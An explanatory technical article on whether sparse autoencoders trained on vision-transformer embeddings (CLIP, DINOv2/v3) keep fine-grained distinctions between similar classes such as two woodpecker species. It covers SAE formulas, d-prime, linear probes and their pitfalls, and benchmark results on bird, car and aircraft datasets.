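# Fine-grained discriminability in vision features, and whether sparse autoencoders capture it

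## What are vision features, sparse autoencoders and fine-grained classes?

The Downy Woodpecker and the Hairy Woodpecker are North American birds with almost the same black-and-white plumage. The main difference is the beak, which is short on the Downy and nearly as long as the head on the Hairy. Even experienced birders can confuse the two without a good look at the beak, according to Towards Data Science's *This Model is for the Birds*. A computer vision model that sorts photographs of birds has the same difficulty, because the two species look mostly the same and the part that differs may cover only a few pixels.

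Such a model turns a photograph into vectors (lists of numbers) called embeddings or, more loosely, features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites an embedding as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Researchers hope that each non-zero entry, called an active sparse feature, stands for something a person can name, such as tree bark or a red crown. If the original embedding separates the two woodpeckers, the question is whether the longer list still encodes the length of the beak.

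An SAE could capture the difference between the species in four senses. First, a classifier might still separate them after the SAE has rebuilt the embedding from its list. Second, a classifier might separate them by reading the whole list directly. Third, it might need only a handful of entries. Fourth, a single entry might be active for long beaks and zero for short ones, which is what most people picture when they hear "interpretable features". Evidence for one of these senses is often weak evidence for another.

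Telling Hairy and Downy Woodpeckers apart is an example of fine-grained recognition. *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images* (Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) describes this as distinguishing subordinate categories that differ little from each other but vary a lot internally, where the best cues are often subtle and confined to a small area. The vectors for a Hairy Woodpecker in flight and a Hairy Woodpecker on a feeder can be further apart than those for a Hairy and a Downy in the same pose, so the distance between two classes means little on its own. The measure d′ divides that distance by the spread within the classes.

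### From a photograph to embeddings

Most encoders that researchers pair with SAEs are vision transformers, a design that *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) brought into wide use. The network cuts an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into square patches of side $P$, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with 16-pixel patches yields 196 patches, each with 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned linear map turns those values into a vector of fixed length (768 numbers in the Base model, 1,024 in Large, 1,280 in Huge), and the network adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. It also starts the sequence with an extra vector that belongs to no patch and is initially the same for every image. A stack of layers then lets every vector draw information from all the others.

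The model outputs one vector per patch, called a patch token, and one vector from the extra slot, called the [CLS] token (short for "class"), which summarizes the whole image. Researchers train SAEs on either kind, and the choice could matter a good deal for small marks. When a woodpecker fills the frame, its beak may take up much of one or two of the 196 patches, while the [CLS] token has to represent the beak, plumage, branch and sky in a single vector.

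What an encoder represents also depends on its training, and two families of encoders appear throughout the literature. One is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which each produce a vector. For every batch of $N$ pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ mismatched ones. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, which gives about a billion mismatched pairs.

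DINO-type encoders learn from images alone. A student network is trained on crops of an image to match the output of a teacher network, whose weights are a slow running average of the student's. A second objective trains the student to match the teacher's output at patches hidden from the student. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) scaled this method to 6.7 billion parameters and a dataset whose core is 1,689 million images from public Instagram posts.

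They also found that the patch tokens grew more similar to the [CLS] token and less local as training went on, which matters for small marks. Accuracy on ImageNet (a standard set of 1,000 object classes) kept rising, but segmentation, the task of labelling each region of an image, got worse after roughly 200,000 steps. Their remedy, Gram anchoring, is an extra loss that keeps the pairwise similarities among an image's patch tokens close to those from an earlier checkpoint. An encoder can therefore have an excellent [CLS] token and mediocre patch tokens, so a result from an SAE on one may not hold for the other.

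### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an embedding

The individual entries of an embedding are hard to interpret by looking at the images that make each one large, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) give the usual explanation, superposition, which means that the network encodes more features than it has dimensions, so different concepts have to share neurons. An embedding with 768 entries can't have a separate one for every bird species, car part and fabric.

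An SAE can have many more features than its input has dimensions. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) expands the 768-number patch tokens of a CLIP model into 24,576 sparse features, 32 for each original dimension. In the paper's example, one such feature might indicate blue plumage. Increasing the number of features may split a general one, such as "woodpecker", into several specific ones, which is called feature splitting.

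The equations are the same for images as for language models, where much of the recent method comes from. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an embedding $x$ with $d$ entries goes through an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

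The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$, which usually lies near the average embedding, and computes $n$ weighted sums of what remains. ReLU then replaces every negative result with zero. The outcome $z$ is the sparse code. The decoder multiplies each sparse feature by that feature's own column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, its decoder direction, and adds everything up to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The residual is $x - \hat{x}$, the part that the reconstruction misses. Training minimises

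$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where the first term is the squared residual and the second, the sum of the sizes of the sparse features, pushes the code towards zeros. A larger $\lambda$ buys a shorter list at the price of a worse reconstruction. The penalty has a side effect, as Gao and colleagues point out: it shrinks all active features towards zero, including the ones that ought to stay large.

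Their alternative is TopK, which drops the penalty and fixes the number of active features in advance:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. On language models, Gao and colleagues got lower reconstruction error with TopK than with ReLU at the same sparsity. Chatzoudis and colleagues, who work on CLIP's [CLS] tokens, keep the $k$ values with the largest magnitude, so their sparse features can be negative. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes BatchTopK for language models. BatchTopK pools the values from a batch of $B$ inputs and keeps the largest $kB$, so an input can have more or fewer than $k$ active features. After training, a fixed threshold determines which features are active.

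All of these losses are lower when an SAE reconstructs embeddings accurately from few features. None includes a term for meaning or species, so any match between the features and human concepts is a by-product that researchers have to check separately.

Two numbers describe how well an SAE does its own job. $L_0$ is the number of non-zero entries in $z$. TopK fixes it at $k$, while for a ReLU SAE researchers report an average. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the squared residual with the error of a trivial guess, the mean embedding $\mu$:

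$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mu\|_2^2}$$

This measure is 0 when an SAE reconstructs perfectly and 1 when it does no better than always guessing the mean. Chatzoudis and colleagues also compute it for each image separately by leaving out the averages.

A toy case with invented numbers shows the steps. Suppose embeddings have three entries, and the mean and $b_{\text{pre}}$ are both (1, 1, 1). The SAE has four sparse features: "woodpecker plumage" with decoder direction (1, 0, 0), "tree trunk" with (0, 1, 0), "long beak" with (0, 0, 1) and "short beak" with (0, 0, −1). For simplicity the encoder uses the same four directions. A Hairy Woodpecker has the embedding (3.0, 2.0, 1.4). Subtracting the offset leaves (2.0, 1.0, 0.4), and the weighted sums are 2.0, 1.0, 0.4 and −0.4. What happens next depends on the rule:

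| Rule | Sparse code | Reconstruction | $L_0$ | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, every encoder bias −0.1 | (1.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0) | (2.9, 1.9, 1.3) | 3 | 0.006 |
| TopK, k = 3 | (2.0, 1.0, 0.4, 0) | (3.0, 2.0, 1.4) | 3 | 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | (2.0, 1.0, 0, 0) | (3.0, 2.0, 1.0) | 2 | 0.031 |

Suppose a Downy Woodpecker in the same pose has the embedding (3.0, 2.0, 0.6). With $k = 2$, it gets the same sparse code as the Hairy, and so the same reconstruction. The SAE accounts for about 97% of the variance of each bird but loses the only difference between them. With $k = 3$, a feature with an obvious name preserves that difference. Using ReLU doesn't in itself prevent the loss, since encoder biases of −0.5 would also eliminate both beak features. Real SAEs have thousands of features that nobody labelled beforehand, and experiments are needed to determine how often they behave like the $k = 2$ row.

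One relation between the four claims follows from the decoder being linear. We can rewrite any linear classifier for $\hat{x}$ as a linear classifier for $z$. So if a linear probe (a linear classifier trained on frozen vectors) can separate two species in the reconstruction, some linear classifier can separate them at least as well in the whole sparse code. There is no such guarantee for a few features or a single one.

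An SAE can have low FVU and low $L_0$ and still be a poor account of an embedding. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE with $k = 1$, which could reconstruct every possible embedding perfectly by giving each its own feature, but would reveal no structure. An SAE's total number of features can also be misleading, because some may have stopped activating. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the features were dead in some of their language-model runs. With countermeasures, 7% were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million features.

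### The test sets

Experiments on fine detail mostly reuse a few public collections of labelled images.

| Dataset | Classes | Images | One class is |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 (CUB-200) | 200 | 11,788 | a bird species |
| NABirds | 555 | 48,562 | a bird species, or one sex, age or plumage of it |
| iNaturalist, 2017 edition | over 5,000 | 859,000 | a species of plant or animal |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 16,185 | a car model |
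| FGVC-Aircraft | 100 | 10,000 | an aircraft variant |
| Dog breeds within ImageNet | about 120 | roughly 150,000 for training | a breed |
| Describable Textures Dataset (DTD) | 47 | 5,640 | a texture word |

CUB-200 is the most convenient of these for naming features. Each image comes with 15 part locations and 312 yes-or-no attributes, so a researcher can check whether a supposed beak feature is active at the beak. Caltech, its distributor, warns that its images overlap with ImageNet's, and that an encoder trained on ImageNet or other Flickr photographs may already have seen the test images. Some of the 200 species are also much harder to tell apart than others. Wah, Branson and colleagues observe in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* that birds share the same basic parts, but a pelican looks very different from a sparrow. Average accuracy over all 200 classes therefore mixes easy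 distinctions with very fine ones.

Experts validated the labels in NABirds, according to the research project Visipedia. The Cornell Lab of Ornithology, which helped create the dataset, labeled males, females and juveniles separately, so about 400 species became 555 classes. Two classes can therefore be the same species in different plumage, and a feature that separates them reflects sex or age.

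*The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset* (Van Horn, Mac Aodha and colleagues, 2017) describes a collection of photographs of visually similar species. Volunteers took the photographs with many kinds of cameras, and several citizen scientists checked each one. The most common species in the training set has about 435 times as many images as the rarest. Another edition of iNaturalist has 10,000 species. *Reconstructing Training Data From Real World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (2024) reproduces some of its class names, which give the full classification from kingdom to species and so make it easy to find pairs from the same genus.

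The counts for cars, aircraft and textures come from Radford and colleagues' list of test sets, with training and test images added together. The dog breeds are a block of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and ImageNet has 1.28 million training images. Stanford Dogs, a smaller set drawn from ImageNet, has 120 classes and 12,000 training images. The classes in DTD, unlike those in the other datasets, are adjectives such as "striped", "lined", "dotted" and "polka-dotted". The same adjective can apply to a shirt, a wall or a fish, so no part of an object identifies the class.

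## What does it mean for features to separate similar classes, and how is it measured?

Suppose a researcher computes one number from every embedding, and it averages 0 for Downy Woodpeckers and 1 for Hairy Woodpeckers. If the standard deviation within each species is 2, most values could belong to either bird. If it is 0.2, hardly any could. Discriminability, written d′ and read "d-prime", comes from the study of signal detection and divides the gap by the spread:

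$$d' = \frac{|\mu_1 - \mu_2|}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the class means and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation within each class. When both classes are equally common and follow normal distributions with the same $\sigma$, the best rule is a threshold halfway between the means. Its error rate is $\Phi(-d'/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 apart and $\sigma = 0.2$, then $d' = 5$, so the threshold is 2.5 standard deviations from each mean and the error rate is about 0.6%. The error rate rises to about 7% at $d' = 3$, 16% at $d' = 2$ and 31% at $d' = 1$.

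An embedding has hundreds of entries, so there are endless ways to get one number out of it. A linear rule takes a weighted sum $w^\top x$, and its discriminability is

$$d'(w) = \frac{|w^\top \Delta|}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two mean embeddings. $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix within the classes, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. Fisher's linear discriminant is the choice of weights that makes d′ as large as possible:

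$$w^* \propto \Sigma^{-1}\Delta, \qquad d'_{\max} = \sqrt{\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta}$$

This maximum is the Mahalanobis distance between the two means.

The direction straight from one mean to the other can separate the classes much less well than Fisher's. Suppose an embedding has two independent entries, one for the bird's overall brightness and one for its beak. The species means differ by 1 on both, but the standard deviation is 2 for brightness and 0.2 for the beak. Weighting the entries equally gives a d′ of about 1, or 31% error. Fisher's weight for each entry is the difference in means divided by the variance, so brightness hardly counts, and d′ rises to just over 5.

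$\Sigma$ is hard to estimate. CUB-200 has about 59 images per species, so two species provide fewer than 120 images, which is too few to estimate an invertible covariance matrix with 768 rows and columns. Researchers can estimate a single $\Sigma$ from the spread within all 200 species, which assumes that every species varies in the same way, or they can skip $\Sigma$ and train a classifier.

### Measures in practical use

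Most experiments report accuracy rather than d′. For a linear probe, researchers fit the weights and threshold on labelled images, usually by logistic regression, and count errors on held-out images. The separate test images are essential because a linear rule can fit almost any labels, even random ones, when the feature vector has more entries than there are training images. A penalty on large weights limits this overfitting, but its strength must be tuned. *Concepts from Representations* (2026), which builds classifiers from sparse concepts, starts from seven penalty settings between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{6}$ and narrows the range in eight halving steps on a validation set.

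The same paper illustrates how easily a comparison using CLIP can go wrong. Its baseline accuracy comes from earlier work that trained probes on image vectors taken before CLIP's final projection into the space shared by images and text, while its own classifier uses vectors in that shared space. Some of the accuracy gap could therefore come from the projection rather than from sparsity.

A nearest-neighbour test needs no training. It assigns an image the class of the most similar labelled images, with similarity computed over the whole embedding, so large, irrelevant variation can easily hide a small mark. Suppose pose, lighting and background vary along 100 independent directions with a spread of 1 each. They contribute about 200 to the squared distance between two random images, give or take 28. A species difference of 1 along the beak direction adds only 1. Predicting species from the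 nearest neighbours would then be barely better than guessing, while a linear probe with the right weights would still have d′ = 5. *Rectified LpJEPA* (2026) gives a real example with a photograph of a tabby cat in front of a laptop. Encoders with dense features, such as SimCLR, retrieved a mixture of cats and laptops as its neighbours, although a probe for cats could have ignored the laptop.

Zero-shot accuracy can be measured for CLIP and similar models. The text encoder turns each class name into a vector, and the predicted class is the one whose vector is most similar to the image's embedding. A low score can mean that the image encoder doesn't represent the difference between, say, a Hairy Woodpecker and a Downy Woodpecker, or that the text encoder captures little of that difference, and the score alone doesn't show which.

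Pairwise accuracy, which is measured on two classes at a time and is 50% for guessing, is the measure closest to d′. CUB-200's 200 species form 19,900 pairs, and most are easy, so a high average can hide failures on the difficult ones. Accuracy on pairs within a genus, or on the pairs that the original embedding separates least well, is more informative. Small pairwise errors can also add up. If a species has ten lookalikes and each accounts for 0.6% errors, up to 6% of its images can be misclassified when the classifier has to choose among all the species at once.

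### A dog feature passes for a beagle feature

Researchers often score a sparse feature by how well it tells one class from all the others, but a feature can score well on this test without separating similar classes. For example, ImageNet's 1,000 classes include 118 dog breeds. A feature that is active on every dog and nothing else would detect every beagle and correctly reject 882 of the 999 other classes, or 88.3%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, would be 94.1%. If the test were instead between beagles and any other single breed, the feature would be active on both. It would classify 100% of the beagles and 0% of the other breed correctly, for a balanced accuracy of 50%.

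In general, a feature that is active on a group of $g$ similar classes out of $C$ gets a balanced accuracy of

$$1 - \frac{g-1}{2(C-1)}$$

against the rest. Restricting the dataset to birds doesn't solve the problem. With 200 species, a feature shared by eight lookalikes scores 98.2% for each of them. Plain accuracy is worse still, since the constant answer "not a beagle" is right for 99.9% of ImageNet.

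SAEs learn features of this sort. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) found 90 features in a late layer of DINOv2 that were each active on exactly the ImageNet classes in a broader category, such as whales or woodwind instruments.

The effect makes some published scores hard to interpret. In *DB-KSVD*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 4,096 features, 32 of them active per image, on DINOv2's [CLS] tokens from ImageNet. For each class, they picked the feature whose average value differed most between that class and all the others, and fitted a classifier to it. Average accuracy over the 1,000 classes was 93.2% with one feature, 95.7% with two and 97.2% with five. They presumably balanced the examples from inside and outside each class, since always answering "no" would otherwise have scored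 higher. If so, a feature that responded to dogs in general would score roughly 93% for every breed. One of the paper's illustrations adds to the doubt, because the machine-written labels of the five most active dictionary features for a cocker spaniel mention chocolate Labradors, groups of dogs, relaxed dogs, black puppies and Scottish Terriers, but no spaniels.

Accuracy over many classes at once has a milder version of the same weakness. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) trained probes on 100 ImageNet classes and mostly got above 90% accuracy for DINOv3, with both embeddings and sparse codes as input. If 20 of the 100 classes formed ten lookalike pairs, a probe could guess at random within each pair, get everything else right, and still reach 90%.

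### Four tests for a sparse autoencoder

With an SAE, researchers also have to choose where to look for the difference.

| Test | What researchers do |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Train a probe on $\hat{x}$ and compare it with a probe on the original embedding $x$ |
| Whole code | Train a probe on all the sparse features in $z$ |
| Few features | Train a sparse probe, which may use only a handful of entries of $z$ |
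| One nameable feature | Find a single entry that separates the classes and fits a description on new images, then raise or lower it and see whether the model's prediction changes |

Since the decoder is linear, a probe that succeeds on the reconstruction has an equivalent on the whole code, but training may not find it. With 24,576 sparse features and 59 images per species, many features will differ between two species by chance. If a probe does well on the reconstruction but badly on the code, the problem is in how the probe was trained.

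A code can also separate two species even when no small subset of its features does. Suppose 25 independent, normally distributed features each have a d′ of 1 between Hairy and Downy. Together they have a d′ of $\sqrt{25} = 5$ and an error of 0.6%. Any five of them have a d′ of only $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$ and an error of 13%, and a single feature has an error of 31%.

Next, suppose a handful of features is enough to separate the classes. One might be active for long beaks that point left and another for long beaks that point right. If half of the Hairy Woodpeckers face each way, each feature alone misses half of them and has a balanced accuracy of 75%. Together, the two features reach 100%. This could be a good account of the difference, even though no single feature represents "long beak".

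*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict score for single features, the AUC, which is the probability that a feature has a higher value on a random example of one class than on a random example of the other. Chance is 0.5. They select the best feature and use its raw value, without training a classifier that could combine several. In the example with 25 features, each would have an AUC of only 0.76.

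Even a feature that separates the classes and has a clear name may have no effect on the prediction. Suppose a dataset happens to show Hairy Woodpeckers on tree trunks and Downy Woodpeckers at feeders. A "tree trunk" feature would separate the two species in that dataset. If a classifier with weights $w$ is applied to the reconstruction, raising sparse feature $j$ by an amount $a$ changes the classifier's score by $a\,w^\top d_j$, where $d_j$ is the feature's decoder direction. If the classifier relies on the beak alone, $w^\top d_j$ is zero for the trunk feature, so editing that feature cannot change the prediction from Downy to Hairy.

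### Why a probe can do better on the code than on the embedding

A sparse code can't contain more information about the species than the embedding, because the SAE computes the code from the embedding alone. The best possible classifier for the embedding is therefore at least as accurate as the best one for the code, since it could run the encoder and then classify the code. But a linear probe is usually not the best possible classifier, and it can be more accurate on the code than on the embedding if the encoder's nonlinear step makes the species easier to separate linearly.

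A linear probe can separate two classes using an SAE's code even when it can't separate them using a perfect reconstruction. Suppose each embedding is a single number $x$, equal to 0 for Downy Woodpeckers, +1 for male Hairy Woodpeckers and −1 for females, with equal numbers of male and female Hairies. Any threshold on $x$ misclassifies at least half of the Hairies or all of the Downies, so the best balanced accuracy is 75%. An SAE with two features, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$, and decoder directions +1 and −1 reconstructs every embedding exactly. The sum of its features is 0 for a Downy and 1 for any Hairy, so a linear probe on the code can classify every bird correctly. A probe on the reconstruction still can't exceed 75%, because the reconstruction is identical to the embedding.

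Something like this may have happened in Olson and colleagues' experiments. A probe trained on the code scored 81.85% on ImageNet, compared with 79.67% for one trained on CLIP's embeddings. The gain was smaller for DINOv2, and for a ResNet (an older type of network) the code did worse than the embeddings. An SAE trained without the sparsity penalty gave about the same results as the embeddings, which suggests that sparsity matters. However, all the probes used the same training settings, and Olson and colleagues warn that more tuning might have raised the baseline.

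Barin-Pacela and colleagues offer a general reason why a nonlinear code could help. Under superposition, an embedding can represent concepts linearly, as a weighted sum, but a weighted sum of the embedding's dimensions may not recover them. For a million concepts with 100 active at once, they estimate that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. These estimates leave out the constant factors in the growth rates, so only the contrast between them is informative. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of dimensions needed grows roughly with the square of the number of active concepts for linear recovery, but only in proportion to it for nonlinear recovery.

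Linear probes may still capture fine distinctions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the limit applies to reading all features with uniformly small error when several are active together, and that average accuracy on real data can behave differently. For example, a single linear rule may separate two woodpecker species very well.

Real SAEs don't reliably provide the benefit either. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested probes on eight text-classification datasets with the language model Gemma-2-2B. Probes on TopK codes averaged 94.63%, and probes on the original vectors averaged 95.62%. In their synthetic data, where the true concepts were known, the decoder directions that SAEs learned were substantially wrong. A slower method that solves for each code separately recovered the concepts when it had the true directions, but didn't help much with the SAE's directions.

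### What a successful linear probe proves

The synthetic data also showed a problem with probes. Some combinations of concepts never occurred in training, so a probe could score well there by relying on a concept that accompanied the right one. On the new combinations, with up to 500 concepts, linear probes reached an accuracy of about 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a method that first recovered the concepts. Similarly, a probe that identifies woodpeckers by the tree trunks they perch on would fail on a photo of a woodpecker at a feeder.

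In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) raise the more basic objection that a probe can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. A network with random weights computes many arbitrary nonlinear functions of its input, and with enough of them, some weighted sum will approximate almost any smooth target. In a simulation with two hidden quantities, about 100 random features were enough for a nearly perfect linear readout.

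They propose to run the prediction in the other direction as well. Forward $R^2$ is the share of variance in the known factors that a linear map of the embedding explains. Reverse $R^2$ is the share of variance in the embedding that a linear map of the factors explains. If an embedding consists of $k$ factors with variance 1 and $M$ unrelated directions with variance $s^2$, the forward value is 1 and the reverse value is

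$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = \frac{k}{k + s^2 M}$$

With two factors and 198 other directions of equal variance, that is 1%.

A test on real encoders used 10,000 generated cartoon scenes in each of two drawing styles, with known positions for four people and two animals. A linear probe predicted the positions from DINOv3's [CLS] token with an average forward $R^2$ of 0.88. The reverse $R^2$, for predicting the embedding from the positions, was 0.18. The twelve position coordinates can't account for everything in an embedding, so a ceiling was also computed from the embedding's main directions of variation. In one of the styles, DINOv3 reached 35% of the ceiling and an untrained copy reached 5%.

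They then trained probes in one style and tested them in the other, using averaged patch tokens. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for DINOv3 and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained network. DINOv3 therefore has structure that partly carries over to new conditions, but the positions make up a modest part of what it represents. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy is "neither necessary nor sufficient evidence for a linear representation". It isn't necessary because, when there are more concepts than dimensions, a probe can fail on concepts that the embedding encodes linearly.

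However, a low reverse score is only weak evidence that a fine distinction is missing. With equal numbers of both woodpeckers and means 1 apart, the species difference contributes a variance of 0.25. If the total variance of the embeddings is 100, the reverse $R^2$ is 0.25% even though d′ is 5. For the same reason, an SAE could drop the difference with almost no increase in FVU. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure gives too little weight to factors on sparse or low-variance directions. The reverse score also depends on the dataset. On simple images of single objects, some untrained networks scored higher than trained ones, because an untrained network's embeddings stay close to the pixels and the factors explain most of the variation in the pixels.

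The comparison with an untrained network is more useful for small details. On cartoon faces, an untrained DINOv3 matched the trained one on the position and size of the face and on skin colour, with $R^2$ above 0.85. On the eyes and mouth, the untrained network never exceeded 0.23, while the trained one reached between 0.67 and 0.99. If a probe can read beak length from a trained encoder but not from an untrained copy, random features are unlikely to explain the probe's success.

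That comparison is only fair if the researcher tunes the penalty for each probe. The untrained network's forward $R^2$ on the cartoon scenes was 0.33 with a fixed penalty and 0.66 with a tuned one. Its embeddings had 14 to 29 times less variance, so the fixed penalty restricted its probe more. Sparse codes and embeddings can also differ in scale, so a shared penalty could favour either. Probes can also fail on crowded images. With two faces in a picture, $R^2$ stayed below about 0.45 for every attribute even with the trained encoder, so a probe that works well on a photograph of one bird may do badly on a photograph of several.

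## How many fine distinctions do vision encoders hold to begin with?

An SAE can't restore a difference that is missing from the encoder's embeddings. If an SAE confuses Hairy and Downy Woodpeckers, researchers need to know how well the original embeddings separate such classes before they attribute the confusion to the SAE.

Large current encoders make most fine distinctions well. Siméoni and colleagues trained linear probes on the embeddings of several encoders. Among these, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP learned from images paired with text, as CLIP did, while DINOv3, its predecessor DINOv2 and Web-DINO learned from images alone.

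| Encoder | CUB-200 | iNaturalist 2021 | Stanford Cars | FGVC-Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 92.4% | 89.8% | 95.0% | 88.2% |
| DINOv2 | 91.6% | 86.1% | 94.6% | 88.5% |
| Web-DINO | 78.9% | 74.1% | 95.0% | 88.8% |
| SigLIP 2 | 90.3% | 82.7% | 96.5% | 88.7% |
| EVA-CLIP | 90.6% | 83.5% | 95.4% | 81.6% |

DINOv3's 89.8% on iNaturalist 2021 is the most striking of these results, because that dataset has 10,000 species. The CUB-200 scores of SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP are slightly uncertain. For each of these two models, the published table lists the same score on CUB-200 as on Caltech-101, a set of everyday objects, and the printed average is correct only if one of the two scores is four to seven points higher. The mistake is probably in the Caltech-101 column, because the image-only encoders all score above 93% there and none of them reaches 93% on CUB-200.

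If all of the DINOv3 probe's errors on CUB-200 fell on 40 of the 200 species, it would misclassify 38% of the images of those species.

This version of DINOv3 also has 6.7 billion parameters, and researchers often train SAEs on much smaller encoders. *Carve VFM* (2026) reports that a DINOv3 model with 86 million parameters reached 89.2% on CUB-200 and 94.3% on Stanford Cars, but only 81.8% on FGVC-Aircraft. The best accuracy an SAE could reach on the small model is therefore lower, by an amount that depends on the kind of object.

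### Nearest neighbours and clusters

The Polish city of Wrocław has several hundred small bronze dwarves, many made in series that share a style. Kargın (2026), in *Which Dwarf Is This?*, tested nearest-neighbour search on 1,691 photographs of 306 of these statues. An encoder got a photograph right if the other photograph it placed nearest showed the same statue. Each class is a single object rather than a species, but the differences between classes are similarly small and local. DINOv3 scored 94.4%, DINOv2 93.1%, SigLIP 2 91.2% and a CLIP model with 32-pixel patches 82.9%.

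Two photographers took 67.4% of the pictures, so a match could partly reflect a shared visit or camera. Kargın repeated the search, excluding other photographs by the same photographer. On the 1,157 photographs that still had a correct match available, accuracy was 85.2% for DINOv3, 81.8% for DINOv2, 75.0% for SigLIP 2 and 54.1% for CLIP. Some of the drop comes from having fewer photographs to match.

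Kargın grouped similar statues into families, and only 13.8% of DINOv2's 116 errors were confusions within a family. Differences in pose, light and background may cause more mistakes than missing detail in the features does.

Such differences could also explain a much larger gap in the tests by Siméoni and colleagues. In searches for photographs of the same Oxford landmark, DINOv3 had a mean average precision of 60.7 on the hard queries and SigLIP 2 had 25.1, although the two models' probe scores on birds differ by about two points. Because the searches tested landmarks rather than birds, SigLIP 2 might lack detail about buildings, or it might have detail that only a probe would pick up.

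Clustering requires no labels. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) scores how well clusters match species, with 1 being a perfect match. DINOv3 scored 0.96, BioCLIP 2 scored 0.77, and the original SigLIP scored 0.68. BioCLIP 2's score seems odd at first, because it is the only one of the three trained on species names at a large scale, and it does extremely well when a classifier has a few labels.

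### When the text encoder is at fault

In *BioCLIP 2*, Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) continued training a CLIP model on 214 million images of organisms, paired with their taxonomic and common names. They compared zero-shot accuracy, where images are classified using only the class names, with accuracy from five labelled images per class, where the text encoder isn't used.

| Encoder | NABirds, zero-shot | NABirds, five images | Insects, zero-shot | Insects, five images | Plankton, zero-shot | Plankton, five images |
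|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 66.5% | 68.2% | 9.0% | 50.6% | 1.3% | 48.2% |
| SigLIP | 61.7% | 64.2% | 27.3% | 54.9% | 2.4% | 47.4% |
| DINOv2 | no text encoder | 73.7% | no text encoder | 14.7% | no text encoder | 48.7% |
| BioCLIP 2 | 74.9% | 92.4% | 55.3% | 89.3% | 3.9% | 50.5% |

CLIP's image embeddings differ between the classes in the plankton set, even though its zero-shot accuracy is near the 1.2% expected from random guessing. With the same image encoder and five labelled images per class, accuracy rises to 48.2%. The zero-shot score is low because the vectors for the class names don't separate the image embeddings by class.

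Zero-shot classification is a linear classifier that chooses the class $c$ with the largest $t_c^\top x$. The text vector $t_c$ takes the place of the weights that a linear probe would learn from labelled images. Zero-shot success therefore proves that some linear rule can separate the classes, but failure only proves that the text vectors are bad weights. Researchers can test whether a linear rule can separate the image vectors by training a probe on the same projected vectors $x$ with plenty of labels.

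A probe needs plenty of labelled photographs, because a handful can also produce bad weights. On NABirds, CLIP scored 66.5% from class names but only 42.7% from one labelled image per class. A single photograph of a Downy Woodpecker also contains a pose and a background, whereas the text vector for its name doesn't. DINOv2's 14.7% on insects therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that its embeddings lack the distinctions, since a probe trained on hundreds of images per species might find them.

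### Traffic cameras and plankton

Most fine-grained test sets consist of reasonably good photographs. *Evaluating 2D and 3D-Aware Vision Foundation Models for Vehicle Attribute Recognition* (Delazeri, Lima and colleagues, 2026) used 24,945 traffic images from the military police of Paraná in Brazil, some of them dark or partly blocked. The images cover 26 vehicle makes and 136 models. Linear probes on DINOv3 reached 93.5% for the make and 95.0% for the model, averaged over classes so that common vehicles didn't dominate. A network that earlier researchers trained on this dataset scored 85.0% and 86.2%.

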